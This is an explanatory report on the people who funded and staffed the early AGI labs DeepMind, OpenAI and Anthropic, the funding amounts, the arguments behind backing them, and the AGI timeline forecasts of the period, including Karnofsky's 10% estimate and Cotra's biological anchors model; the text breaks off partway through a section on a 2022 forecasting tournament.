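# What the Early Backers of AGI Labs Believed, and Which Beliefs Held Up

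## Who backed the first AGI labs, and on what reasoning?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are labs that set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. DeepMind started in Britain in 2010, OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015 and Anthropic, also in San Francisco, in 2021. Part of their first money and many of their first staff came from people who thought AGI might be a catastrophe. In this report, "early backers" are the founders, investors, grantmakers and employees who helped the labs before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at least partly because AGI worried them.

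Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders, saw no contradiction in helping to build a technology one fears. He said the benefits would be huge and the goal was to reduce the harms without halting the work, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which draws on more than 80 interviews for the New York Times. His answer rests on an argument with several steps, and the backers did not all rely on the same steps.

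### The money, 2010 to 2022

In 2010 few people would fund research into AGI. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had once been the second-best chess player in the world under 14, needed a wealthy investor who would. He and his co-founders, Suleyman and Shane Legg, had a connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and a leading figure among people who worried about the technology. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, and Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million). Metz and colleagues describe the pitch, including the year Hassabis spent preparing to talk to Thiel about chess, but they don't report that Thiel himself feared AI, which makes him the least certain example of a worried backer among the people named here.

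Elon Musk met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, in 2012 and invited him to lunch at SpaceX. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if disaster struck the Earth, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of possible disasters. Musk sat silent for almost a minute. He later invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor the company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, missed DeepMind's first funding round but joined the next two through his investment fund and ended up with about 1% of the company.

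These were small sums by later standards. A blogger's reconstruction, *Two great recent startup stories* (2025), puts DeepMind's funding rounds at £2 million in February 2011, £15 million the following winter and £25 million in 2013. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about £400 million, though reports in dollars range from $400 million to $650 million. The company filings used in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* imply that Thiel's Founders Fund owned 27% at the sale and Musk 3%. The fund owned more than any one founder, but the three founders together owned 31%, and a DeepMind spokesperson said that they always had a majority on the board. Musk tried to raise money to stop the sale but failed.

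OpenAI followed in December 2015. It was a nonprofit, so its first backers were donors and got no shares. OpenAI (2015) announced that Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research had together committed $1 billion. Altman, who then ran a startup incubator, and Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that figure would sound hopeless. He proposed $1 billion instead and promised to cover whatever the others did not, in an email that Citizen Digital's *OpenAI publishes Elon Musk's emails* dates to 22 November 2015.

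OpenAI received only about a seventh of the $1 billion pledged. OpenAI (2024) put the nonprofit's total receipts at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or roughly $135 million. The gap is less damning because the announcement of the pledge also said OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years. But the lab did run short of money. By OpenAI's account, Musk withheld funds in late 2017 while he and the other founders argued over a for-profit company, and Hoffman paid for salaries and operations in the meantime.

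Sources disagree on how much Musk gave in total. A court order published on FindLaw puts it at about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020. Eight quarterly payments would come to $40 million, so the total makes sense only if he made about five. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) reports that an earlier ruling put the figure at over $44 million. Musk's side has claimed that the $38 million was about 60% of OpenAI's early funding, according to LegalReader, which cites the Guardian. Based on OpenAI's totals, he gave at most a third. Both shares can be right only if the "early" period ended well before the other donors had finished paying.

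One of those other donors was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and now called Coefficient Giving. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, in three yearly payments of $10 million, which was more than a fifth of the $135 million. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly because it hoped to gain influence through the partnership (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

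Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, left to start Anthropic. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reports that at least nine colleagues joined them, while Metz and colleagues put the total at about 15. Tallinn led the first funding round, which Anthropic (2021) announced in May 2021. Moskovitz also invested, as did the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, the investor James McClave and the nonprofit Center for Emerging Risk Research.

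Anthropic's second round, in 2022, raised $580 million, nearly five times as much as the first. The company had about 40 staff when it announced the round, which was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also took part, and Tallinn, McClave and the Center invested again. Bankman-Fried invested $500 million through FTX and its sister firm Alameda, according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*. If all of it went into this round, his companies supplied about 86% of the money. FTX later went bankrupt, and the shares, by then about 8% of Anthropic, passed to the bankruptcy estate.

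| Date | Lab | Backer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind | Thiel and his venture firm | £1.4 million |
| 2012 | DeepMind | Musk | $5 million |
| Second and third rounds, by 2013 | DeepMind | Tallinn | About 1% of the shares at the end |
| December 2015 | OpenAI | Musk, Altman, Thiel, Hoffman and others | $1 billion pledged, about $135 million received |
| 2016 to 2020 | OpenAI | Musk (part of the sum above) | About $38 million |
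| March 2017 | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years |
| May 2021 | Anthropic | Tallinn, Moskovitz, McClave, Schmidt and others | $124 million |
| 2022 | Anthropic | Bankman-Fried, Tallinn, McClave and others | $580 million |

### The argument behind the money

The labs had four kinds of backers. Founders start a lab and write its rules, while minority investors own shares but cannot outvote the founders. A grantmaker gives money without taking ownership, and staff contribute years of work. Several people had more than one role. Musk was a minority investor in DeepMind and then a founder of OpenAI. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI and was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy before he founded Anthropic. Hassabis was also an early investor in Anthropic, according to Sherwood News' *Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's CEO and founder*.

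Many of these people knew each other. The grant page disclosed that, when Open Philanthropy made its grant, Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

Their shared case has to be pieced together from emails, announcements and interviews. It runs like this:

1. AGI is possible, and there is time to prepare for it, or at least a chance to.
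2. Someone will build it anyway.
3. The likely builder is Google, which should not have it alone.
4. People inside a lab can make it safer.

The conclusion is that people who fear AGI should found, fund or join a lab that takes the danger seriously.

The first premise concerns whether AGI is possible and when it might arrive, but it does not require a specific date. OpenAI wrote in its 2015 announcement that AI systems would one day match people on "virtually every intellectual task", and that it was hard to predict when. A backer does need a timeline, meaning a set of probabilities for when AGI arrives. People often shorten a timeline to its median, the year by which they give AGI a 50% chance. Someone whose median is 2045 may still give it a 10% chance by 2025, and that 10% can be reason enough to act. The argument fails if AGI is certain to arrive next year, because safety research would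 come too late, or if it is certain to be two centuries away, because funding could wait.

The moral case for backing an AGI lab depends mostly on the claim that someone would build AGI even if the backers did not. If nobody else would have built it, the backers were creating the danger they feared; otherwise, they could affect only who built it, how and when. Altman started from the premise that others would build it in May 2015, when he emailed Musk to propose a new lab.

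The premise about Google explains why anyone needed a new lab. After 2014, a worried researcher could have joined DeepMind and worked on safety there, but Musk rejected that option. Before Google bought DeepMind, he had told Hassabis, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." He meant Google's co-founder Larry Page, whom he thought careless about the danger.

If insiders cannot make a lab safer, a lab full of people worried about AI's risks is just one more competitor. But Metz and colleagues write that DeepMind's three founders believed their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world.

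Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A new lab may do some good from within and still do more harm by speeding everyone else up. The backers also needed to believe that the good outweighed that harm.

The reasoning of OpenAI's founders depended on every premise in the list. DeepMind's founders did not need the premise about Google, and in 2014 they acted against it by selling their company to Google, on condition that nobody used their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversaw any AGI. They were relying on these conditions to serve the purpose that independence had been meant to serve. Anthropic's founders were leaving OpenAI, which was supposed to be the counterweight to Google, so concern about Google can hardly have been their only reason. Dario Amodei disliked the commercial direction that OpenAI had taken with Microsoft's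 money, and according to Metz and colleagues, he and others asked the board to remove Altman before they left. After that, they could still believe that insiders make a lab safer, but probably only if those insiders run it.

Minority investors needed to believe much less. To justify paying $5 million for 3% of DeepMind, Musk only had to think that a close view of the company was worth the money, not that he could steer it. Investors could also buy shares to make money, so a purchase is poor evidence of what they believed about the dangers of AGI. At the reported price of $600 million, Thiel's fund stood to receive about $164 million from the sale to Google, even if every premise about safety was false.

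A gift with no shares attached is better evidence of what a backer believed. Open Philanthropy relied most on the premise about insiders, since its case for the grant depended on the partnership. It hardly needed the premise about Google, and named DeepMind and OpenAI together as the two labs most worth being close to. Its case required only a fair chance that transformative AI would come within 20 years, meaning AI with an effect on the world like that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

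An employee can make a narrower version of the argument, that if they didn't take the job, someone else would and would do it with less care. They can believe this without having any opinion about Google.

### Two tests for each belief

Whether a belief proved true and whether it was reasonable when the backers held it are easy questions to confuse, but they can have different answers.

Suppose a bet pays £10 for every £1 staked if a fair die lands on five or six. Taking it is right even though the bettor will lose two times in three, because each £1 staked returns £3.33 on average. Losing doesn't make the bet a mistake, just as winning the lottery doesn't make the ticket a good purchase.

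Open Philanthropy wrote of its grant that it was willing to invest a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact." A funder who says this in advance expects to lose most such bets, so one loss does not show that it misjudged the odds.

Without limits, this defence could excuse almost anything. A bettor needs grounds for thinking the die is fair, and ought to have an answer if a bystander has just said that it is loaded. So the second test depends on the evidence and arguments that people had at the time, including the objections they heard. The size of the possible loss also matters. If a losing throw costs a further £5 on top of the stake, the average result falls from a gain of £2.33 to a loss of £1, even though the chance of winning is unchanged. A $30 million grant that achieves nothing wastes $30 million, but one that speeds up a dangerous race does far more harm, much of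 it to people who had no part in making the grant.

Before asking whether a belief came true, one has to settle what it was, and many beliefs are too vague to be proved wrong. In February 2018 Musk wrote that Tesla's chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small but not zero, which hardly any outcome could refute. OpenAI says that when he left soon afterwards, he put OpenAI's own chance of success at zero, which any success would refute. ChatGPT seems to have done so, since it sent Google hurrying to release its own chatbot. But Musk may have meant that the chance was zero without far more money. In December 2018 he wrote that OpenAI needed billions a year "immediately or forget it", and the next year Microsoft invested $1 billion.

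Beliefs about counterfactuals are even harder to test, since nobody can observe a world in which OpenAI never existed. For these beliefs, the first test can only estimate how likely they are to be true, based on what rival labs were doing at the time.

### How far to trust the evidence

The founders' private emails are the best guide to what they thought, because they wrote them at the time and mostly for each other. They are also a check on the founders' later memories. Musk told CNBC in 2023 that he had meant OpenAI to be an open-source nonprofit, the opposite of Google (Thier, 2023, *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*). But in 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, had written to him that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI and that it need not share the science, and Musk had answered "Yup".

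The emails are a selective record, since many of them are public because one side in a lawsuit chose to release them. In the body of its 2024 post, OpenAI shortened Musk's billion-dollar email with ellipses. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) gives a fuller text, in which Musk compares the sum with what Google and Facebook were spending and then adds, "This is real." Those three words make the pledge read like a promise rather than a matter of appearances. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the case, called the founding emails "highly suggestive" in March 2025 but, as Law360 reports, did not think they were enough by themselves.

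Open Philanthropy's public page on the OpenAI grant is about as good as evidence gets for the sum, date and terms, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, published the same terms. The page is a less complete record of motive. OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication, and the person who investigated the grant did not write it. Open Philanthropy also said on the page that explaining its full thinking on the size of the grant would be prohibitively difficult. The reasons it gave are probably sincere, but they are limited to what it was willing to publish and have OpenAI review.

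Recollections are the least reliable evidence, especially on the order of events. Musk and Page quarrelled at a birthday party in Napa Valley over whether machines might replace humanity, and Page accused Musk of favouring his own species. Isaacson places the party in 2013, but Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, place it in July 2015. The earlier date would help explain why Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. If the later date is right, the quarrel came a year and a half after the sale and only months before OpenAI was founded, so Musk's distrust of Google must have had an earlier cause. Musk's estimate that Google once controlled about three-quarters of all AI talent also calls for caution, because he gave it in April 2023, long after he had broken with OpenAI and while he was setting up a competitor, xAI.

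Musk's suit against OpenAI came to trial in the spring of 2026. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the founders did not want any one person to control AGI. He spoke under oath and was open to cross-examination, but his account also helped the defence, which portrayed Musk as the man who wanted control. The 2015 announcement, which predates the dispute, supports Altman on this point, since it called for AI to be spread as widely and evenly as possible.

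The verdict doesn't help in choosing between the two sides, because the jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. After two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims. Under the verdict form, jurors were to stop once they found the claims out of time, according to Mondaq's Chinese legal commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*.

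## When did the backers expect AGI to arrive?

Critics of the early backers often say that they thought AGI was a long way off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had introduced Demis Hassabis to Peter Thiel, made this charge publicly in December 2025 in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) and invited people to refute it. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had bad timelines, as did effective altruists, a movement of people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. As late as 2020, he said, Open Philanthropy's position centred on a median about 30 years away, and the leaders who disagreed mostly thought AGI would take longer. He also believes that these forecasts controlled funding, which is a separate dispute.

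He is roughly right about Open Philanthropy's median. But several people close to Open Philanthropy expected AGI much sooner, and it justified its AI work by the chance of an early arrival, regardless of its median. Yudkowsky doesn't accept that as a defence. He compares it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that the ship will sink within the week, just as the passengers are starting to listen to someone shouting about lifeboats.

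The timelines people call "long" have also become shorter. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2045 for automating all remote work, then 20 years away, as a good example of a long timeline. He quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wrote that long timelines had "gotten crazy short". In the mid-2010s, a median 20 years away would have been much earlier than most AI researchers expected.

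### What the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI said

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, gave an unusually precise forecast in 2011, about a year after the company started. He told the interviewer Alexander Kruel that he put a 10% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster intervened.

In 2013, Yudkowsky's median date for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was about 2035. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the same circle, had a median of about 2080, and Yudkowsky was trying to understand why. The two had talked to each other and read much the same arguments. Both attached wide ranges to their dates.

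OpenAI's founders were vaguer. In November 2014 Elon Musk wrote in an online comment, soon deleted, that something seriously dangerous might happen within five years, or ten at most. He didn't say that the danger would be AGI. When he and the others announced OpenAI a year later, they gave no date for AGI. In November 2018 Greg Brockman gave a talk titled "Can we rule out near-term AGI?" and answered that nobody could. These statements include no probabilities and are compatible with a median estimate of 2025 or 2060, so they neither support nor refute the charge against the backers.

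### What AI researchers expected

Backers in 2016 had very little useful expert opinion to consult on when AGI would arrive. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy that year, complained that most surveys had polled enthusiasts, people who were not AI scientists, or attendees of a particular conference. He made an exception for the part of a survey in which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote to the 100 most-cited living AI scientists and received 29 replies.

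Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a slightly lower bar than AGI. They told the scientists to assume that research would continue without major disruption, and asked by what year they thought the probability that such a machine existed would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070. The averages were much later (2034, 2072 and 2168) because some people gave very distant dates.

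In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey. They contacted 1,634 researchers and got 352 replies, about one in five. The sample came from two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, according to Longterm Wiki. Alexander (2017), in *SSC Journal Club*, thought it was a pretty good cross-section of mainstream opinion in the field. Taken together, the researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by 2061. But when the question was about automating every human job, the estimate was about 120 years.

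Those two answers conflict, because a machine that does every task better than people could presumably do every job too, if anyone wanted it to. If rewording the question can move the date by 75 years, many of the researchers probably had no settled timeline. They gave more definite dates for single tasks. The study's abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, includes forecasts that AI would beat people at translating languages by 2024, writing a high-school essay by 2026 and writing a bestselling book by 2049.

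In 2016, AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI. The 80 who replied were still more cautious. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it to take more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen.

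Muehlhauser concluded that people knew very little about when human-level AI would arrive. In 2016, he gave a 70% chance that it was between 10 and 120 years away, or between 2026 and 2136. He was also suspicious of how forecasts clustered. Someone with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner would need a visible path and anything later sounds overconfident. From a chart of past predictions, he thought the median forecast had moved later by about a year for every year that passed.

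His range seems to conflict with his claim that he could "confidently predict" no such machine within 10 years. A 70% range leaves 30% outside it, and if half of that fell before the range began, he was giving a 15% chance to something he had confidently ruled out. But he called the range unstable and uncertain, so it would be a mistake to read much into either end.

### Open Philanthropy's 10%

The most important forecast for Open Philanthropy came from its executive director, Karnofsky (2016), who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He wrote that without this view, Open Philanthropy would probably still have worked on AI, but would not have made it so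 high a priority.

As well as the loose definition of transformative AI, a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, he gave a detailed one that listed three kinds of system, any of which would count:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a change.
- AI that could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half its wages, at about the cost of employing people.
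- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-based technology advanced enough to drive such a change.

AI could count as transformative without being AGI. A system that transformed chemistry and medicine but couldn't run a shop might qualify, so AGI by 2036 is somewhat less likely than transformative AI by then.

Karnofsky gave the surveys little weight in arriving at the 10%, because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He described them as close friends and admitted that they were relatively junior and not a representative sample. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic.

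The advisers first asked whether a few general methods could produce every human ability, or whether each ability needed its own. If each needed its own, building a machine with all of them could take a very long time. If a few methods were enough, progress could come quickly in many areas at once. Deep learning, in which a large network of simple units learns from examples, looked like evidence that a few might be enough. In the main image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. Similar methods had improved speech recognition, and in March 2016 they helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five.

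The three advisers and three other early-career researchers then listed the kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI couldn't. The list was not obviously long, nothing on it clearly needed decades of trial and error, and many of the problems seemed like they might share a solution. Karnofsky concluded that deep learning, plus perhaps one to three more equally broad breakthroughs, might be enough. The group's combined estimate was at least a 10% chance within 20 years.

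He also said his estimate would have been lower if the list of problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had given different estimates. To show that he didn't give every speculative idea a 10% chance, he gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

The choice of advisers is the weak point. Karnofsky worried that people who answer surveys about AGI may be unusually excited about AI, and the same worry applies to researchers willing to spend months listing the obstacles to AGI. Outsiders also couldn't check the conversations, because nobody had published them. He accepted this, and wrote that he didn't expect the post alone to convince readers.

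"At least 10% by 2036" is a minimum, so it barely constrains the median. If the chance were the same every year, 10% in 20 years would put the median more than 130 years away. The yearly chance of developing a new technology probably isn't constant, and the average answers to Müller and Bostrom's survey are a better guide to how such forecasts are usually spread over time. Those averages were 2034 for a 10% chance and 2072 for a 50% chance. So someone who accepted Karnofsky's figure could have had a median in the 2070s, or a much earlier one.

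When Open Philanthropy explained its grant to OpenAI in March 2017, it wrote that work on AI risk would be "disproportionately important" if transformative AI came "sooner than expected (within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner)". Since it counted an arrival within 20 years as sooner than expected, its median estimate must have been later than 2037. It made the grant largely because it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI did come early.

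### Shorter timelines in private

Some of the best evidence against the charge of long timelines is an exercise Toby Ord ran in 2017 with colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that studied risks to civilisation. Each person drew a curve showing how likely they thought AGI was by each year, without seeing the others' curves. Ord published the results on 22 December 2025 in reply to Yudkowsky. The medians of the eight curves were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

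The middle of these estimates is 2034, which was then 17 years away, and removing any one person would not change it. The average is later, about 2041, because two people expected AGI in the second half of the century. But six of the eight had medians within 18 years, which contradicts what Yudkowsky said about effective altruists in Oxford.

Ord read the dates from the original curves, so they don't depend on his memory. But the sample has limits. He described the participants as well-known members of staff without naming the others, and Bostrom, who ran the institute, wasn't among them. They were also researchers, not funders, though they had ties to the backers. Open Philanthropy funded the institute and hoped to improve its connections with OpenAI.

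The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, remembers 2017 as the year of the "Great AI Timelines Scare". DeepMind's successes at Go had already unnerved people when a couple of leading machine-learning researchers who worked on AI safety began to argue that AGI was about five years away. They expected progress to come mainly from scaling, or training larger networks with more computing power. MacAskill thinks that they were right about scaling but expected AGI too soon, and that his own views at the time were wrong.

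MacAskill also recalls that many other people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, had timelines of 10 to 20 years. This is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's post from the year before. An adviser with a median of 2032 would give transformative AI more than a 50% chance by 2036, and "10% or greater" would be a true but very odd way to report that. Perhaps the advisers changed their minds within a year, or MacAskill is thinking of different people. Perhaps Karnofsky chose a number low enough to defend against sceptics. MacAskill calls part of his account a subjective impression, and it is eight years old. One detail can be checked against a better record. He remembers Ord's median as 15 years, which would be 2032, but Ord's own curve had 2034.

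Some people who took short timelines seriously kept quiet about it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalls a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. They feared that if word got out, others would conclude that AI was important enough to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

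This is one person's memory of one event. It names no one and can't show how common the practice was. Another commenter in the same discussion gives a different reason for silence. While working at a Berkeley research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, he asked someone at Open Philanthropy for their view on a question. They declined to answer because they didn't want grantees to adopt the funder's opinions. If either habit was widespread, forecasts published before ChatGPT would make the backers' timelines look longer than they were. That would count against Yudkowsky's account of what insiders believed, but not against his complaint about what they told the public.

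### How "biological anchors" led to 2050

By 2018 Open Philanthropy was planning to give away much more money and wanted a firmer basis for its timeline than Karnofsky's conversations. Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher there, spent much of the next two years on the question. She released a draft report in 2020, and it was still a draft when she discussed it on the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

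Cotra's method was a new version of one that Muehlhauser had dismissed. The old version was to estimate how much computation the human brain does, then predict when a computer of equal power would become affordable. Muehlhauser objected that estimates of the brain's computation differed enormously, and that having powerful hardware doesn't mean knowing how to program it. Cotra still used the brain as a yardstick, but asked how much computation it would take to *train* a transformative system. In deep learning, a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, instead of a person writing the program by hand, so enough computation can replace some of the programming that Muehlhauser thought was missing.

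Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. She took several reference points, or "anchors", from biology. The smallest was the computation a brain does during a human childhood and youth. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The largest was the computation done over the course of evolution by all the animal brains that led up to ours, which may have been about 10⁴¹ operations, or 100 million billion times as many.

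She thought the truth probably lay between these extremes. Three of her anchors, which together got 65% of the weight, assumed a network that does about as much computation as a brain. They differed in how long the network has to act before it gets feedback. A network that waits weeks for feedback needs far more computation per lesson than one that gets it within seconds. Another anchor, based on the amount of information in the human genome, got 10%, evolution got 10% and a human lifetime got 5%. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the last 10% covered the chance that every anchor was much too low.

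Next she estimated how fast this bill would become affordable. Three things help:

1. **Falling prices.** Cotra assumed that the computation one dollar can buy would double about every two and a half years.
2. **Better algorithms.** She assumed that the amount of computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, up to a limit.
3. **Willingness to spend.** She assumed that by 2025 someone would pay $1 billion for a single training run, and that this sum would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the American economy.

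Between 2025 and 2050, ten doublings would make computation about 1,000 times cheaper. If algorithms improved at the same pace, they would contribute another factor of about 1,000. Spending would rise from $1 billion to perhaps $500 billion, a factor of 500. It would reach its limit in the early 2040s and could then grow only as fast as the economy. Multiplied together, these factors would make the largest affordable training run in 2050 equivalent to one about 500 million times as large as the largest in 2025.

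The last step was to compare the two estimates for each year. The median was the year by which the affordable amounts of computation covered half of Cotra's probability. The model gave a 10% chance by 2031 (according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*), about 17% by 2036 and 50% soon after 2050. These are the dates when training would become affordable, and someone would still have to do it. Cotra stated her own view as 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050. Her figure for 2036 was very close to Karnofsky's, but she also gave a median, which he hadn't.

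Cotra's definition of transformative AI was more demanding than Karnofsky's. As the forecaster Matthew Barnett pointed out in reply to Yudkowsky, Cotra meant software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. The economy grows by 2% to 3% a year, so it would have to grow by 20% to 30%, enough to more than double in four years. AI that could do most jobs would have met Karnofsky's definition immediately, but it would meet Cotra's only if it could also produce that much growth. Yudkowsky treats her median as a median for AGI, but someone could expect AGI several years earlier and still agree with her.

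The median also depended heavily on the inputs. One reader remembers replacing the values in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own and getting a median of about 2030. A deeper doubt is whether we can learn anything from evolution or the brain about how much compute it takes to train a machine that works differently. A defender of the method, in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, says it relies on a claim that the gap between natural and artificial designs is about the same size in different fields. He admits the support for this claim is small and fragile. He still thinks the method, though flawed, is better than any other way of predicting timelines.

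Karnofsky had a similar opinion. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a series on his blog Cold Takes, he called the method the best available for making a best guess. In a follow-up for sceptics, he argued that it could bound the date but not pinpoint it. He gave his own timeline in the same 2021 series: more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The head of Open Philanthropy therefore had a median ten years later than Cotra's, as Yudkowsky remembered. The defender of the method, who had some inside knowledge, also agrees that "~30 year median timelines" was a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's view around 2020.

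By December 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had a working model in which AI speeds up AI research before it becomes transformative, an effect Cotra's model had left out. Davidson's model implied significantly earlier dates, but Open Philanthropy spent a year adding features, gathering feedback and checking it, and published it only after ChatGPT's release.

In August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Cotra publicly moved her median forecast from 2050 to about 2040, a revision that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also notes. Two years earlier, she had given a 15% chance by 2036. She now gave 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036.

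### The forecasts side by side

The table lists the forecasts in order. They use different definitions, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| Who | Date of statement | What they were forecasting | Probability or median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2013 | Intelligence explosion | Median about 2035 |
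| Carl Shulman, as Yudkowsky reported | 2013 | Intelligence explosion | Median about 2080 |
| Most-cited AI scientists (Müller and Bostrom) | Published 2014 | AI that does most professions as well as a typical person | Median answers: 10% by 2024, 50% by 2050 |
| OpenAI's founders | December 2015 | Human-level AI | No date given |
| Luke Muehlhauser | 2016 | AI that does most professions as well as a typical person | 70% chance that it arrives between 2026 and 2136 |
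| Holden Karnofsky | May 2016 | Transformative AI (2016 definition) | At least 10% by 2036 |
| Conference researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2016 | AI better than people at every task | 50% by 2061 |
| AI association fellows (Etzioni) | 2016 | Superintelligence | 7.5% expected it within 25 years |
| Eight staff at the Future of Humanity Institute | 2017 | AGI | Medians from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle |
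| A couple of AI safety researchers, as MacAskill recalled | 2017 | AGI | About five years |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI (tenfold faster growth) | 15% by 2036, 50% by 2050 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2021 | Transformative AI | More than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 |
| Ajeya Cotra | August 2022 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 |

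## Have their timelines proved wrong, and did those timelines decide the funding?

Most of the backers' forecasts are for dates that have not yet arrived. As of October 2026, nobody has shown that any AI system meets Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI, and the most criticized medians, Cotra's 2050 and Karnofsky's 2060, are decades away. The only medians to have passed without AGI date from 2017. One of the eight people in Toby Ord's exercise that year had a median of 2024, and the researchers who alarmed William MacAskill in 2017 expected AGI in about five years. The next median to arrive is Shane Legg's, in 2028.

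A forecast can look wrong well before its date, though, if progress is much faster than the forecaster assumed. The dates for several smaller predictions from the same period have now passed, and most of those predictions were too cautious.

### The predictions that have come due

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, and 89 experts on AI or other catastrophic risks. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with Cotra's 2020 model, which predicted when transformative AI would arrive by estimating when people could afford the computation to train it.

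Cotra and the superforecasters disagreed most sharply about spending. Cotra had assumed that by 2025 someone would spend $1 billion on a single training run. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. They also expected spending to double only about every eight years, which would put the most expensive run of 2050 at about $300 million.

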